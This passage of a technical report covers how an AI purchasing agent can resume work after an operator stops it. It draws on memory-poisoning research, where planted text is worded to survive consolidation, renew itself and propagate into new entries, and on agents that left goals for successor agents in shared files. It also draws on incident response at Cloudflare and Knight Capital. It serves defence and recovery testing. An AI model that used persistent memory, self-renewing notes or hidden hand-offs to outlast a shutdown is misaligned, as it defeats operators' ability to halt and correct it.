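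The other methods need control of the subagent's machine or of the services it uses. The operator can stop the purchasing agent's private subagent by killing its container, as long as everything the subagent started is inside. Killing C would cut off the repairs team, so the operator should withdraw A's delegation and have the services refuse any request made under it. The repairs team can then decide whether to take over C's unfinished work. D runs on the courier's computers, so the operator can't kill it. If D has already booked a van for the gloves, somebody has to ask the courier to cancel the booking.

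## Long-term memory and behaviour after a restart

Suppose the purchasing agent's processes have ended, its credentials no longer work, the 02:00 reorder is no longer in the scheduler and neither subagent is working for it. The memory store still contains the note that the glove order is unfinished. Fences and revocations don't affect this note because it grants no permissions. If an engineer restarts the agent the next morning with new credentials, the agent may read the note and place the order.

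### How text becomes memory and returns

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a session can build on an earlier one only if software saves text and later puts it back into the model's input. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into six phases. Four of them bring text from one session into another:

1. Writing: the model calls a tool to save an entry, or a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep.
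2. Storage: software indexes the entry and may later shorten it, merge it with others or drop it.
3. Retrieval: when a new task arrives, software selects entries and adds them to the model's input.
4. Use: the model plans and acts with those entries in front of it.

The other two phases are sharing memories between agents, and forgetting them or rolling them back.

A memory manager may run on its own schedule. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues point out in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) that systems such as Mem0 process conversations separately from the agent. Such a manager could save a note about the glove order at 14:02, after the operator has killed the agent, so the operator has to stop the manager too.

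Many stores select entries with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a task with embedding *q* and a stored entry with embedding *m*, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

*similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)*

The software then retrieves a fixed number of the highest-scoring entries, which can undermine a stop if the operator's instruction is not among them. For example, the operator might add an entry that says "all purchasing suspended pending review". For a task about glove stocks, an older entry that says "glove order unfinished" may score higher, and the model may see only the older one.

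Memory takes several forms, and some of them are outside the memory store:

| Form | How a later session uses it | What an operator may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and saved facts | the runtime adds them to the model's input | a temporary fact can look like a standing rule |
| Summaries | they stand in for a longer history | they can repeat a note that someone has deleted |
| Embeddings | software searches them to choose entries | the index can outlast the original text |
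| Saved skills | the model follows them as procedures | the agent may have based newer skills on them |
| Cached plans and model state | the runtime continues from them | deleting a memory may not change them |
| Shared files | other agents read them during their own work | they are not in the memory store at all |

Cached model state consists of numbers that the model computed from earlier text and that the runtime keeps to save time. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model made different decisions when it reused this state than when it recomputed the state from the same visible text. An operator who reads only the text could therefore miss something that affects the next session.

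Information can also change meaning when an agent saves it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the account details but not the date, and in July it pays an invoice into the old account. In another test that Lin and colleagues describe, agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

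### How the order resumes

At 08:00 the stockroom manager asks the restarted agent to check supplies. The software searches the memory store and retrieves "glove order unfinished". With low stock and an open order in its input, the model reasonably chooses to complete the order. The agent's new credentials are valid, so every permission check passes, and quiescence still holds.

The note was accurate when the agent wrote it, but it leaves out the stop, the reason for it and the payment whose outcome is unknown. A more useful entry would read, "Operator stopped this order at 14:00. Payment outcome unknown. Do not continue without approval." A killed agent can't write that, so the operator or the runtime has to. Even then, the software might not retrieve the entry, or the model might not follow it. A rule in the purchasing system that refuses this order until a person approves it wouldn't depend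 on the software retrieving the entry or the model following it.

### Sleeper memories

Several research groups have shown that stored text can redirect an agent's later sessions. The researchers planted the text themselves and often worded it to survive and take effect, so the results do not measure how often an ordinary agent resumes its work after a halt.

Pulipaka and colleagues studied false memories that have no visible effect until a later conversation. They gave six models documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, each with planted text meant to make the model save a false memory about its user. Of the 700 cases, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs or style, and 200 concerned actions the agent should take. The researchers then tested the memories in new sessions without the document, using a simulated agent environment for the actions. The table gives results for models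 that wrote their own memories with a tool:

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Acted on the instruction once retrieved, in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
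| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The paper's headline range of 60–89%, shown in the last column, counts only sessions in which the model already had the memory in its context and the new task was related to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the instruction 6.5% of the time, retrieved a saved instruction in a related task 94% of the time, and acted on a retrieved one 60% of the time, so the chance of all three was less than 4%. The rates for the whole chain, from document to action, were 3–66% for related tasks and 0–5% for unrelated ones.

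A restarted agent usually goes back to the same job, so most of its old notes will relate to its new tasks. Fewer false instructions got into memory when a separate memory manager wrote the notes, but the rate still reached 82.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Memories that renew themselves

Some memory stores keep only recent text, so an old entry should eventually disappear. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text that caused the agent to save it again during later tasks. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash with two kinds of memory.

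One kind of memory kept a fixed amount of recent history. Newer text pushed out ordinary planted text, but the self-renewing text was still present in every one of more than 20 later rounds. The other kind was a searchable store of 3,000 entries, where the self-renewing text accumulated about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary planted text.

The planted command succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent kept its history word for word. The rate was about 12% when the agent wrote short reflections instead, and between 3% and 15% when it distilled its experience into lessons. Summarising removes a lot of planted text, but not consistently enough for an operator to rely on it.

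An honest agent can also renew a memory. If the purchasing agent ends every session by copying its open tasks into a new list, the glove order will stay in recent memory until someone closes it.

### Surviving consolidation and forgetting

Memory systems also merge and summarise entries (consolidation), replace old facts with newer ones (updating) and drop entries that seem unimportant (forgetting). In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted an entry, ran 10 to 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, and then asked questions designed to activate it.

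| Operation | Planted entry still worked after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | Accuracy on ordinary questions after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 96% | 92% | 81% |
| Updating | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Forgetting | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Consolidation did more damage to the useful memories than to the planted one. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 81%, while the planted entry lost only four points. The planted entry was optimised to survive rewriting, so an unoptimised one would probably degrade sooner. Still, the test gives an operator little reason to expect routine consolidation to remove a harmful entry.

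Wang and colleagues also found that a model can be selective about what it saves to memory but still follow what it reads there. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted entry 88% of the time when other software had written the memory. In Hermes Agent, an open-source agent where the model also decided what to save, the rate was 12%. The two tests used different agents and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the sleeper study. An operator should not expect a careful model to ignore a bad note already in its memory.

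### One exposure, many later tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through long series of tasks. Their benchmark has 155 series covering office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. They added the text to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks and update its memory as normal. They compared five memory systems.

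These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on series that stayed in one area, before the researchers optimised the wording:

| Memory system | Later tasks in which planted text returned | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the planted goal | Returns that included a newer copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 18% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 22% |
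| Memora | 86% | 20% | 38% |

The last column matters most for cleanup. The researchers separated *persistence*, in which the original entry comes back, from *propagation*, in which a later session has written the text into a new entry or rewritten an old one. With Memora, 38% of the returns included a newer copy, so deleting only the original would not have removed the text from those sessions. Optimised wording raised the share to between 37% and 63%, depending on the system.

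Waiting weakened the effect of the planted goal, but not reliably. In series of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four areas, the agent carried out the goal less often over time with four systems, but with Letta it kept doing so in around 15% of tasks. Filling the memory with ordinary conversation beforehand weakened the effect much more. After about 50 sessions of earlier history, the agent carried out the goal in at most about 5% of later tasks with any system, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, it still did so at least once in 45% of the series.

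### From planted text to an ordinary halt

An ordinary note might have less effect than planted text because nobody has worded it to survive, but it might also have more. The purchasing agent's note describes the agent's own legitimate task in the agent's own words, so there is no reason for a model trained to reject suspicious instructions to reject it.

The closest evidence in Lin and colleagues' survey comes from an experiment in which the agents wrote the memories themselves. The researchers gave the agents harmful goals in their starting instructions. Some agents saved those goals where a later agent would find them, and the later agent pursued them even when it ran on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead, so removing the tool may not stop an agent from leaving instructions for its successor.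 Because the harmful goals came from the researchers, this experiment doesn't show how often agents pass on goals in ordinary halts either.

### Why deleting one entry may not be enough

Suppose the operator deletes the memory "glove order unfinished". A scheduled process may already have used it overnight to write a weekly summary that says "gloves are short, complete the reorder". The agent may also have saved a skill called "finish interrupted orders", and a planning file may list the gloves under Monday. Lin and colleagues say that traces of a deleted memory can remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons, shared stores and audit records.

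Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, measured this with skills that an agent had written for itself, with nothing planted. After each of five rounds of command-line tasks, the agent wrote short skills based on its experience and kept all of them. Its success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round, with 105 skills, and then fell to 50.0% in the fifth, with 179. The researchers identified eight harmful skills and tried to undo the 12.3-point drop:

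| What they removed | Points recovered | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The eight harmful skills | 1.7 | 10.6 |
| Those skills and everything derived from them | 6.7 | 5.6 |

One harmful skill dealt with conflicts in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The agent had used this skill as a reference when writing two newer ones, and both stayed in use after the researchers deleted the original. With these two in place, the agent kept failing four of the seven Git tasks in a separate test set.

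The main test had only 50 tasks and the uncertainty in each round was large, so the exact split in the table may not hold elsewhere. Whatever the split, a mistake can spread from one skill to another because the agent sees its existing skills when it writes a new one. The new skill can repeat an old skill's mistake without mentioning the old skill, so a search for the old skill's name would miss the new one.

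Reading the remaining entries one by one can miss those that are harmless alone but cause harm together, or that matter only in a certain situation. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *MemPoison*, built 1,227 cases, including some of both types. Checking each entry as the agent saved it worked fairly well against single bad entries but much less well against these two types. For example, the purchasing agent could have three notes: an order is unfinished, orders under 50 boxes need no approval, and the supplier accepts orders by email. A reviewer might approve all three, and the agent could still combine them and email an order for 40 boxes.

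### Deletion, rollback, quarantine or a fresh start

| Method | What the company loses | How the glove order could still resume |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one entry | that entry, and any useful fact in it | from a summary, skill or file based on it |
| Delete the entry and everything derived from it | useful memories that share the same source | from copies that nobody recorded |
| Roll back to a snapshot | everything the agent has learned since | if the snapshot already contains the order |
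| Quarantine | use of the blocked entries, and reviewers' time | through a route the block does not cover |
| Fresh start | all preferences, lessons and records of open commitments | from shared files, emails or the supplier's website |

Agents are not very good at selective deletion. Chen and colleagues' *MemSecBench* covers 310 cases and 24 combinations of runtime, memory system and model. Planted text reached the memory store in 84.2% of runs, and in 50.3% it then caused the harmful result the researchers had defined. In a separate test starting from the same saved memory, the researchers asked the agent to clean up. Among runs where the text had been stored, the agent removed the planted meaning and kept every required legitimate memory in 56.1%. An operator who can edit the store directly may do better than an agent acting on a general request.

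Deletion is hardest when one entry mixes something useful with something harmful. *memorywire* (2026) describes PurgeBench, a test that plants 30 harmful entries and scores the recovery as

*score = H(E, U) × R*

*E* is the share of harmful entries removed, *U* is the share of useful memory kept, *H* is their harmonic mean, and *R* measures how well the system prevents the harmful content from returning. A method that removes 90% of the harmful entries, keeps 80% of the useful memory and has an *R* of 0.5 scores about 0.42. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Every automatic method that preserved the rest of the store failed on the mixed entries. Detectors that look for suspicious wording scored 0.036 overall, because the planted facts sounded plausible.

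The test's designers chose to score wiping the store as zero, but an operator with a dangerous agent may reasonably prefer losing its memory to risking a return.

With rollback, the operator does not have to judge each entry but does have to know when the trouble began. Rollback can also remove the information that keeps an agent from repeating an action. A snapshot from 13:00 has no record of the payment sent just before 14:00, so an agent restored from it may pay again. ChronoMem, a system in Lin and colleagues' survey, restores whole snapshots but does not attempt to reverse effects outside the memory. Lin and colleagues add that a rollback must preserve deletions made since the snapshot. Otherwise it can bring back data that a customer has asked the company to erase.

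Quarantine keeps an entry but stops the agent from retrieving it. The company can reverse this, and investigators keep their evidence. *memorywire* quarantines the mixed entries until a person reviews them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a gentler system, DREAM, which reduces the influence of suspicious memories over repeated "sleep cycles" and leaves ordinary ones stable. That may suit routine maintenance, but it seems too slow after an emergency stop, and a note about an unfinished order may not look suspicious.

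Restarting the agent with an empty memory store removes the most information, but the agent can learn about the order again from the supplier's reminder email. The restart also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps any behaviour it learned in training.

For most halts, a combination seems best. The operator can save a read-only copy of the store, quarantine whatever the stopped run wrote or changed, and restart the agent with a short list of open commitments that a person has checked. The list would include the glove payment, which may have gone through, and an instruction that nobody should reorder until the supplier confirms.

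### Recording lineage before deletion

To find everything derived from the note, the operator needs its *lineage*, a record of which entries each later entry came from. A simple rule is to treat a new entry as a descendant of every entry that was in the writer's context at the time. Repeating this for each descendant finds the rest. Shang and colleagues report that existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent was using when it wrote a new one, so removing skills by lineage in their experiment required information that a real operator would lack.

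If the operator deletes the original entry first, they lose the best starting point for finding its descendants. The entry's text can help find reworded copies, and its ID may be the only link to later entries. It is safer to stop every program that writes to the memory, save a copy, trace and quarantine the descendants, and delete last. The lineage record can survive the deletion because it needs only IDs, not the deleted text.

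The simple rule can also remove too much. Lin and colleagues report a test of LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. The researchers deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations:

| How the system wrote its memories | Derived memories lost | Question-answering score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One summary for each whole session | 73.0% | 27.8, then 13.8 |
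| Summaries of four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8, then 30.7 |

A session summary depends on every turn in the session, so deleting one turn means deleting the whole summary. Smaller summaries limit the loss, but the company has to choose them before anything goes wrong. Afterwards, it can rebuild some of the lost entries from the sources that remain. Lin and colleagues describe a repair method that does this and also keeps memories with independent support, much as VERA keeps a subagent running if another team still authorises it. Some of the faults still returned after the repair.

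### Testing whether the behaviour resumes

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a recovery is harder to prove than an attack. One successful attempt shows that an attack works, but proof of recovery has to cover every place from which the old influence could return. Their survey drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens once a repaired agent starts learning again.

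None of the studies above tests an ordinary halted agent, but their methods could be combined to do so. For the purchasing agent, a test might go like this:

1. Stop everything that writes to the memory, then copy the memory store, cached plans and shared files as they were after the halt.
2. Prepare three versions: one untouched, one cleaned by the method under test, and one from a matching agent that never had the glove order.
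3. Start each version in a sealed test environment, with new credentials and imitation supplier, payment and email services.
4. Give each the same ordinary tasks, some about stockrooms and some unrelated, without mentioning the order.
5. Record what reaches the imitation services, and inspect the stored memories directly.
6. Let the agent keep saving and consolidating memories for many sessions, then repeat the tasks.

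The untouched version shows whether the test can detect a resumption. If the agent never orders gloves in that version, the lack of an order in the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked. The version without the order shows how often the agent would buy gloves anyway because stocks are low. The tasks also need a score for ordinary work, since an agent that does nothing would otherwise pass.

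Direct inspection matters because the store can hold a memory that a search doesn't return. In one *MemoryDojo* banking run, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned facts that omitted it. A different question, or a change to the search software, might have retrieved it. An agent's claim to have forgotten something is also weak evidence. *MemSecBench* bases its verdict on the stored memories, even when the agent has made a delete call or reported success.

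The number of runs limits what a clean result can show. If a test finds no resumptions in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*, or roughly *3/n*

Twenty test runs without a resumption are compatible with a resumption rate of almost 14%, and it takes about 300 such runs to lower that limit to 1%. Even that limit applies only to the tasks, model and memory software tested. If the company changes any of these before the restart, it needs to run the test again.

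## How incidents are contained in distributed systems

When a company finds out that it has to stop an agent, the agent is usually still working, and no one yet has a full list of its tokens, tasks and notes. Security teams have long had the same problem with intruders, as have engineers with faulty software. An operator can borrow their methods to the extent that agents behave like intruders or faulty software.

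### Containment, eradication and recovery

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish three jobs:

- *Containment* keeps the incident from spreading, for example by moving an infected machine to an isolated network.
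- *Eradication* removes whatever would let the intruder stay or return, such as malware, hijacked accounts and the flaws that let the intruder in.
- *Recovery* restores normal operation, often from clean backups, and confirms that everything works.

For the purchasing agent, containment would mean pausing the queue workers and having services refuse its permissions. Eradication would mean deleting the 02:00 reorder and quarantining the note about the glove order. Recovery would mean restarting the agent with a checked list of open commitments.

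The order of containment, eradication and recovery matters. If a team starts deleting an intruder's accounts before containing the intrusion, the intruder can use one account to create another. If it restores the system before finishing eradication, the intruder can return to a working system. The team may also reinstall the malware by restoring a backup made after the break-in. Nelson and colleagues therefore tell teams to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to fix the root cause before putting a restored system back into use.

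These jobs can overlap. Recovery can start before the response ends, and a team deleting malware may find a machine it had not contained. Containment can also lapse. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure should last, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. For example, pausing the purchasing agent's queue workers contains a waiting reorder only until a colleague restarts the workers.

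### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

In October 2023 an intruder broke into the login company Okta and obtained credentials for systems at Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network. Cloudflare noticed the resulting attack on 18 October. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that responding promptly had allowed Cloudflare to contain the attack.

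The company still had to *rotate* the stolen credentials, which means replacing each one so that the old version stops working. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that the company missed one token and three service accounts (accounts that programs use) out of thousands of credentials, because staff mistakenly believed these were unused. The intruder began trying the missed credentials four weeks later.

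| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November | The intruder starts testing the credentials |
| 15 November | The intruder enters the internal wiki and bug database |
| 16 November | The intruder creates an account that looks like an employee's |
| 22 November | The intruder installs remote-access software |
| 23 November, 16:00 | An automatic alert reaches the security team |
| 16:35 | The team disables a stolen service account |
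| 17:23 | The team finds and disables the account the intruder created |
| 21:31 | The team blocks the intruder's known network addresses |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | The team removes the remote-access software |

The account from 16 November was a spare, in case Cloudflare disabled the stolen one. The team disabled the stolen account a week later, but the spare remained active for another 48 minutes, and the remote-access software stayed on the server until the next day. The intruder's last known activity came 18 hours after the team disabled the stolen account.

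To rule out anything missing from its logs, Cloudflare then rotated more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from a new data centre back to the manufacturers. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. The main effort lasted until 5 January. CrowdStrike, brought in for an independent check, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, and Prince and colleagues report that the intruder reached no customer data.

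A credential that nobody seems to use is the least disruptive one to revoke. Either nothing breaks, or staff learn from the failure what depended on it. An operator stopping the purchasing agent should therefore revoke its key for a supplier it no longer buys from, along with the tokens it uses every day.

### Knight Capital's failed fix

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, losing more than $460 million. No intruder was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

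Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the markets. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 it began installing new code that would replace Power Peg and reuse the flag that switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades.

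Staff looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders reaching those servers then started Power Peg there too.

Engineers often respond to a bad update by restoring the previous version. At Knight, the previous version contained the fault, and the new code kept it from running. The same could happen if engineers blame Monday's update for the purchasing agent's behaviour and restore Sunday's version. If that update also introduced the rule that large orders need approval, the restored agent can place them without asking.

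Knight could have stopped the losses, which averaged about $10 million a minute, by disconnecting the router from the market before looking for the fault. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software stopped new orders when the account passed it. The SEC announced that Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

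### Outages that outlast their cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a type of outage that continues after its trigger is gone. A temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's reaction keeps it overloaded.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

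Now suppose that each caller who gets no answer tries again once, a second later. The database answers 300 of the first 3,000 requests. The other 2,700 return with 3,000 new ones, so the database receives 5,700 requests in the next second. Restarting the cache may not help, because it starts empty and can refill only from the database's answers, many of which now arrive after the callers have given up. The engineers have to turn requests away until the database catches up.

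Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 failures of this type. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55%, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by rejecting or slowing requests. Outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours, most often 4 to 10 hours. Companies tend to publish reports only on severe outages, so milder cases may be shorter. Such failures are uncommon, but Huang and colleagues attribute at least 4 of 15 major Amazon Web Services outages in a decade to them.

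At Twitter, a test with heavy traffic lengthened the queue of waiting requests. The longer queue used more memory, and clearing memory slowed the service, which lengthened the queue further. Operators reduced traffic to its pre-test level, but the share of successful requests kept falling and stayed below the required level until they restarted the service.

Stopping many agents at once could trigger the same kind of failure. If a company revokes a thousand agents' tokens together and every agent responds by requesting a new one, the requests could overload the server that processes the revocations. In Deochake's test, a model instructed to ignore authentication errors kept trying after every refusal. It seems safer to pause the runtimes before revoking their tokens, and to program them not to retry after a revocation. The company should also restart its workers gradually, because otherwise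 the tasks that built up during the halt will all start together.

Engineers can look for these weaknesses in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. A company could include a mass shutdown of agents among the conditions it models.

### Acting at once or mapping the intrusion first

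Responders have to choose between closing the access they have found and first looking for the rest. Closing one route may alert the intruder, who may then switch to another, as the spare account at Cloudflare would have allowed. The damage continues while responders wait. Some teams move the intruder into a sandbox and watch. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment this way can be dangerous because the intruder may gain further access, and they advise consulting the legal department first.

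Even after a quick response, responders need to search thoroughly. Nelson and colleagues point out that if responders check only the systems they already know about, the incident can continue unnoticed elsewhere indefinitely.

The Knight case supports acting at once, because the losses were growing by the minute, there was no intruder to alert, and disconnecting one system would have ended the trading. Mapping the intrusion first makes more sense when an intruder is moving slowly and probably has several ways in. An agent can pose both problems, since it may act as fast as Knight's router and have as many ways in as an intruder.

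For an agent, the best choice is probably to impose a broad block that the company can later lift, and then map what is behind it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends something similar for agents with a hidden fault that a later event activates. The company starts by revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing connections, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. It can do this without knowing where the fault is.

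Such a block also stops useful work, so someone needs the authority to order it. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the incident policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down systems. Otherwise, an engineer on duty at 02:00 may spend an hour looking for a manager to approve stopping every purchase in the company.

Responders also need a private way to communicate. The intruder at Cloudflare read internal tickets, including some about the company's response to the Okta break-in. An agent with access to the ticket system could read the plan for stopping it.

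### Preserving evidence

Evidence helps responders find what else they have to stop, but containment and eradication can destroy it. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, and reinstalling its operating system erases the disk. Killing an agent's runtime may erase the only list of its subagents and remote tasks.

Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting the integrity of incident data and recording what responders do. The record of responders' actions is particularly useful with agents because, if a file disappears at 14:06, investigators need to know whether the agent or an engineer deleted it.

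*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent systems, requires termination to produce a final record of the agent's state, not just delete the process. It also requires every revocation to specify what happens to operations in progress. However, a faulty runtime that writes its own final record may write a wrong one or none. An operator can get a more trustworthy record by suspending the agent's container and copying it from outside.

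Investigators need to preserve more than the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends preserving logs stored outside the agent and hashing the model, startup prompts, skills, tool definitions, memory databases, search indexes, summaries and policy settings. Investigators also need copies of these items, because a different hash shows that a skill has changed but not what it used to contain.

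Investigators who have only part of this evidence may repair the wrong component. The same paper notes that comparing only model weights can miss the places where a fault is more likely. Malicious code in an installed package does not prove that anyone trained the model to misbehave. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns of the same risk of misdiagnosis when companies use AI to help investigate.

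### What carries over to agents

| Practice | In an ordinary incident | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | list hardware, software, data and suppliers' services | also list tokens, queued tasks, timers, subagents and memory stores |
| Isolation | disconnect the affected machine | disconnect the agent, and ask other companies to stop tasks they have accepted |
| Rotation | replace every credential the intruder may have | also revoke tokens made through exchanges and those that subagents hold |
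| Rebuilding | restore from a clean backup | also restore prompts, skills and memories from sources the agent could not change |
| Drills | practise with staff and suppliers | also practise with a task running, a timer set and a subagent at work |

Nelson and colleagues recommend that companies update their inventories automatically. This matters more for agents, because an agent can start a subagent or schedule a task in a second.

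A company rebuilding a group of agents has to account for the connections between them. If it cleans one agent and reconnects it to a shared memory that it has not yet cleaned, the agent may download the old instructions again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that restored agents must not resynchronise with uncleaned memory. It also advises denying ordinary agents the backup system's login and keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, because an agent that can delete backups could prevent recovery.

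Drills can cause incidents. In October 2011, ten months before its router failed, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with test data. On Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A company that practises stopping its purchasing agent should use simulated suppliers and delete the test orders afterwards.

The SEC also criticised Knight because, after that loss, it changed the system that had failed but did not broadly consider whether others could also send erroneous orders. A company that has just stopped one agent should check whether its other agents have the same unrecorded timers and shared keys.

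### What is different about agents

Unlike an intruder, the purchasing agent has access that the company gave it. The definition of a cybersecurity incident that Nelson and colleagues use begins with events that endanger systems "without lawful authority", but it also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so an agent that breaks its instructions can still cause an incident. However, the responders may find no stolen password or suspicious login. If the agent orders 200 boxes of gloves within its budget, every log entry looks normal, and only someone who knows that the stockroom needed 40 can see the problem. An employee who misuses a valid account is similarly hard to detect.

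When one route closes, an agent can also choose another, as it might after a failed request. Human intruders do this too, and the one who broke into Cloudflare tried several systems that refused access. Ordinary software is more predictable. Zhou and Zhang explain that in conventional distributed systems the code fixes which component calls which, while an agent works out its next steps as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside information. Responders can read the router's code to find out where it sends orders, but they cannot learn which supplier the model will try next from the agent's runtime.

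Containing a distributed agent requires controlling what it is permitted to do on every route. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* describes containment as a rule that the whole system enforces continuously. No action, identity, data or change of state may cross the authorised boundary unless an independent check allows it. The rule has to hold even if someone misconfigures the network or the agent finds an unknown flaw.

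Part of an agent's state is ordinary language, which makes eradication harder. Security software can recognise known malware by its hash, but it has no comparable way to identify a note such as "glove order unfinished". Chen and colleagues argue that harmless information can become unsafe when later reuse gives it more authority, a wider scope or a longer life than it had at first. "The manager approved the supplier" may be an accurate record of one purchase in May. If the agent turns that record into a general rule, it may use the supplier for orders that nobody approved.

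Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store information from permission to let it influence a later action. A company could keep the May record for its accounts while its software prevents the agent from treating the record as approval for a new order. This is a useful alternative to deletion only if the software that loads memories enforces the distinction.

Shared workers make isolation harder as well, since taking the ordering subagent offline would also stop the repairs team's purchases. Incident responders sometimes accept such disruption, for example when they shut down a server that several departments use. With agents, they may be able to avoid it by withdrawing only one team's delegation.

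### The case that this is ordinary incident response

Many of the failures in earlier sections can happen without AI. Khan's test workflows contained no language model, and their effects still happened after cancellation. Queues redeliver messages when a worker dies, and a gateway that misses a revocation notice will still admit a program whose access was revoked, whether or not AI is involved. Agents make such faults more frequent or more damaging, but the remedies come from existing engineering.

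The features that distinguish agents also have precedents. Employees have misused valid accounts, intruders have changed routes, and companies have had to untangle shared service accounts. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* argues that calling agents "rogue" hides the practical causes of incidents. It attributes the behaviour to persistent pursuit of narrow objectives combined with powerful tools, reduced safeguards, misconfigured or exploitable infrastructure, poor recognition of the environment and failure to ask for help. Engineers can work on each of these causes without resolving questions about the model's intent.

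A separate plan for AI shutdowns could make the response worse. The security team already has people on call, contacts at suppliers and experience of working under pressure. A new team with its own rarely used plan would have to build all that, and the two teams might give conflicting orders during an emergency.

*AIR* (2026) builds incident response into the agent's own loop. After each step, the system checks whether the last action caused an incident. If so, the agent uses its tools to contain the damage and restore a safe state, then helps write a rule that checks future plans for the same mistake. This could work well for an agent that deletes the wrong file, but it is a poor basis for an emergency stop because the agent has to cooperate and keep the access that the operator may want to remove.

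### The case that it is not

Incident response normally aims to remove an intruder or a fault and return to a system the company trusts. With an agent, recovery may restore the same model that chose the unwanted actions. A clean backup of the purchasing agent includes its model and its task, so if their combination caused the behaviour, the backup contains the cause, as the earlier version of Knight's software did. OpenAI's agents resumed their behaviour after a halt in July 2026.

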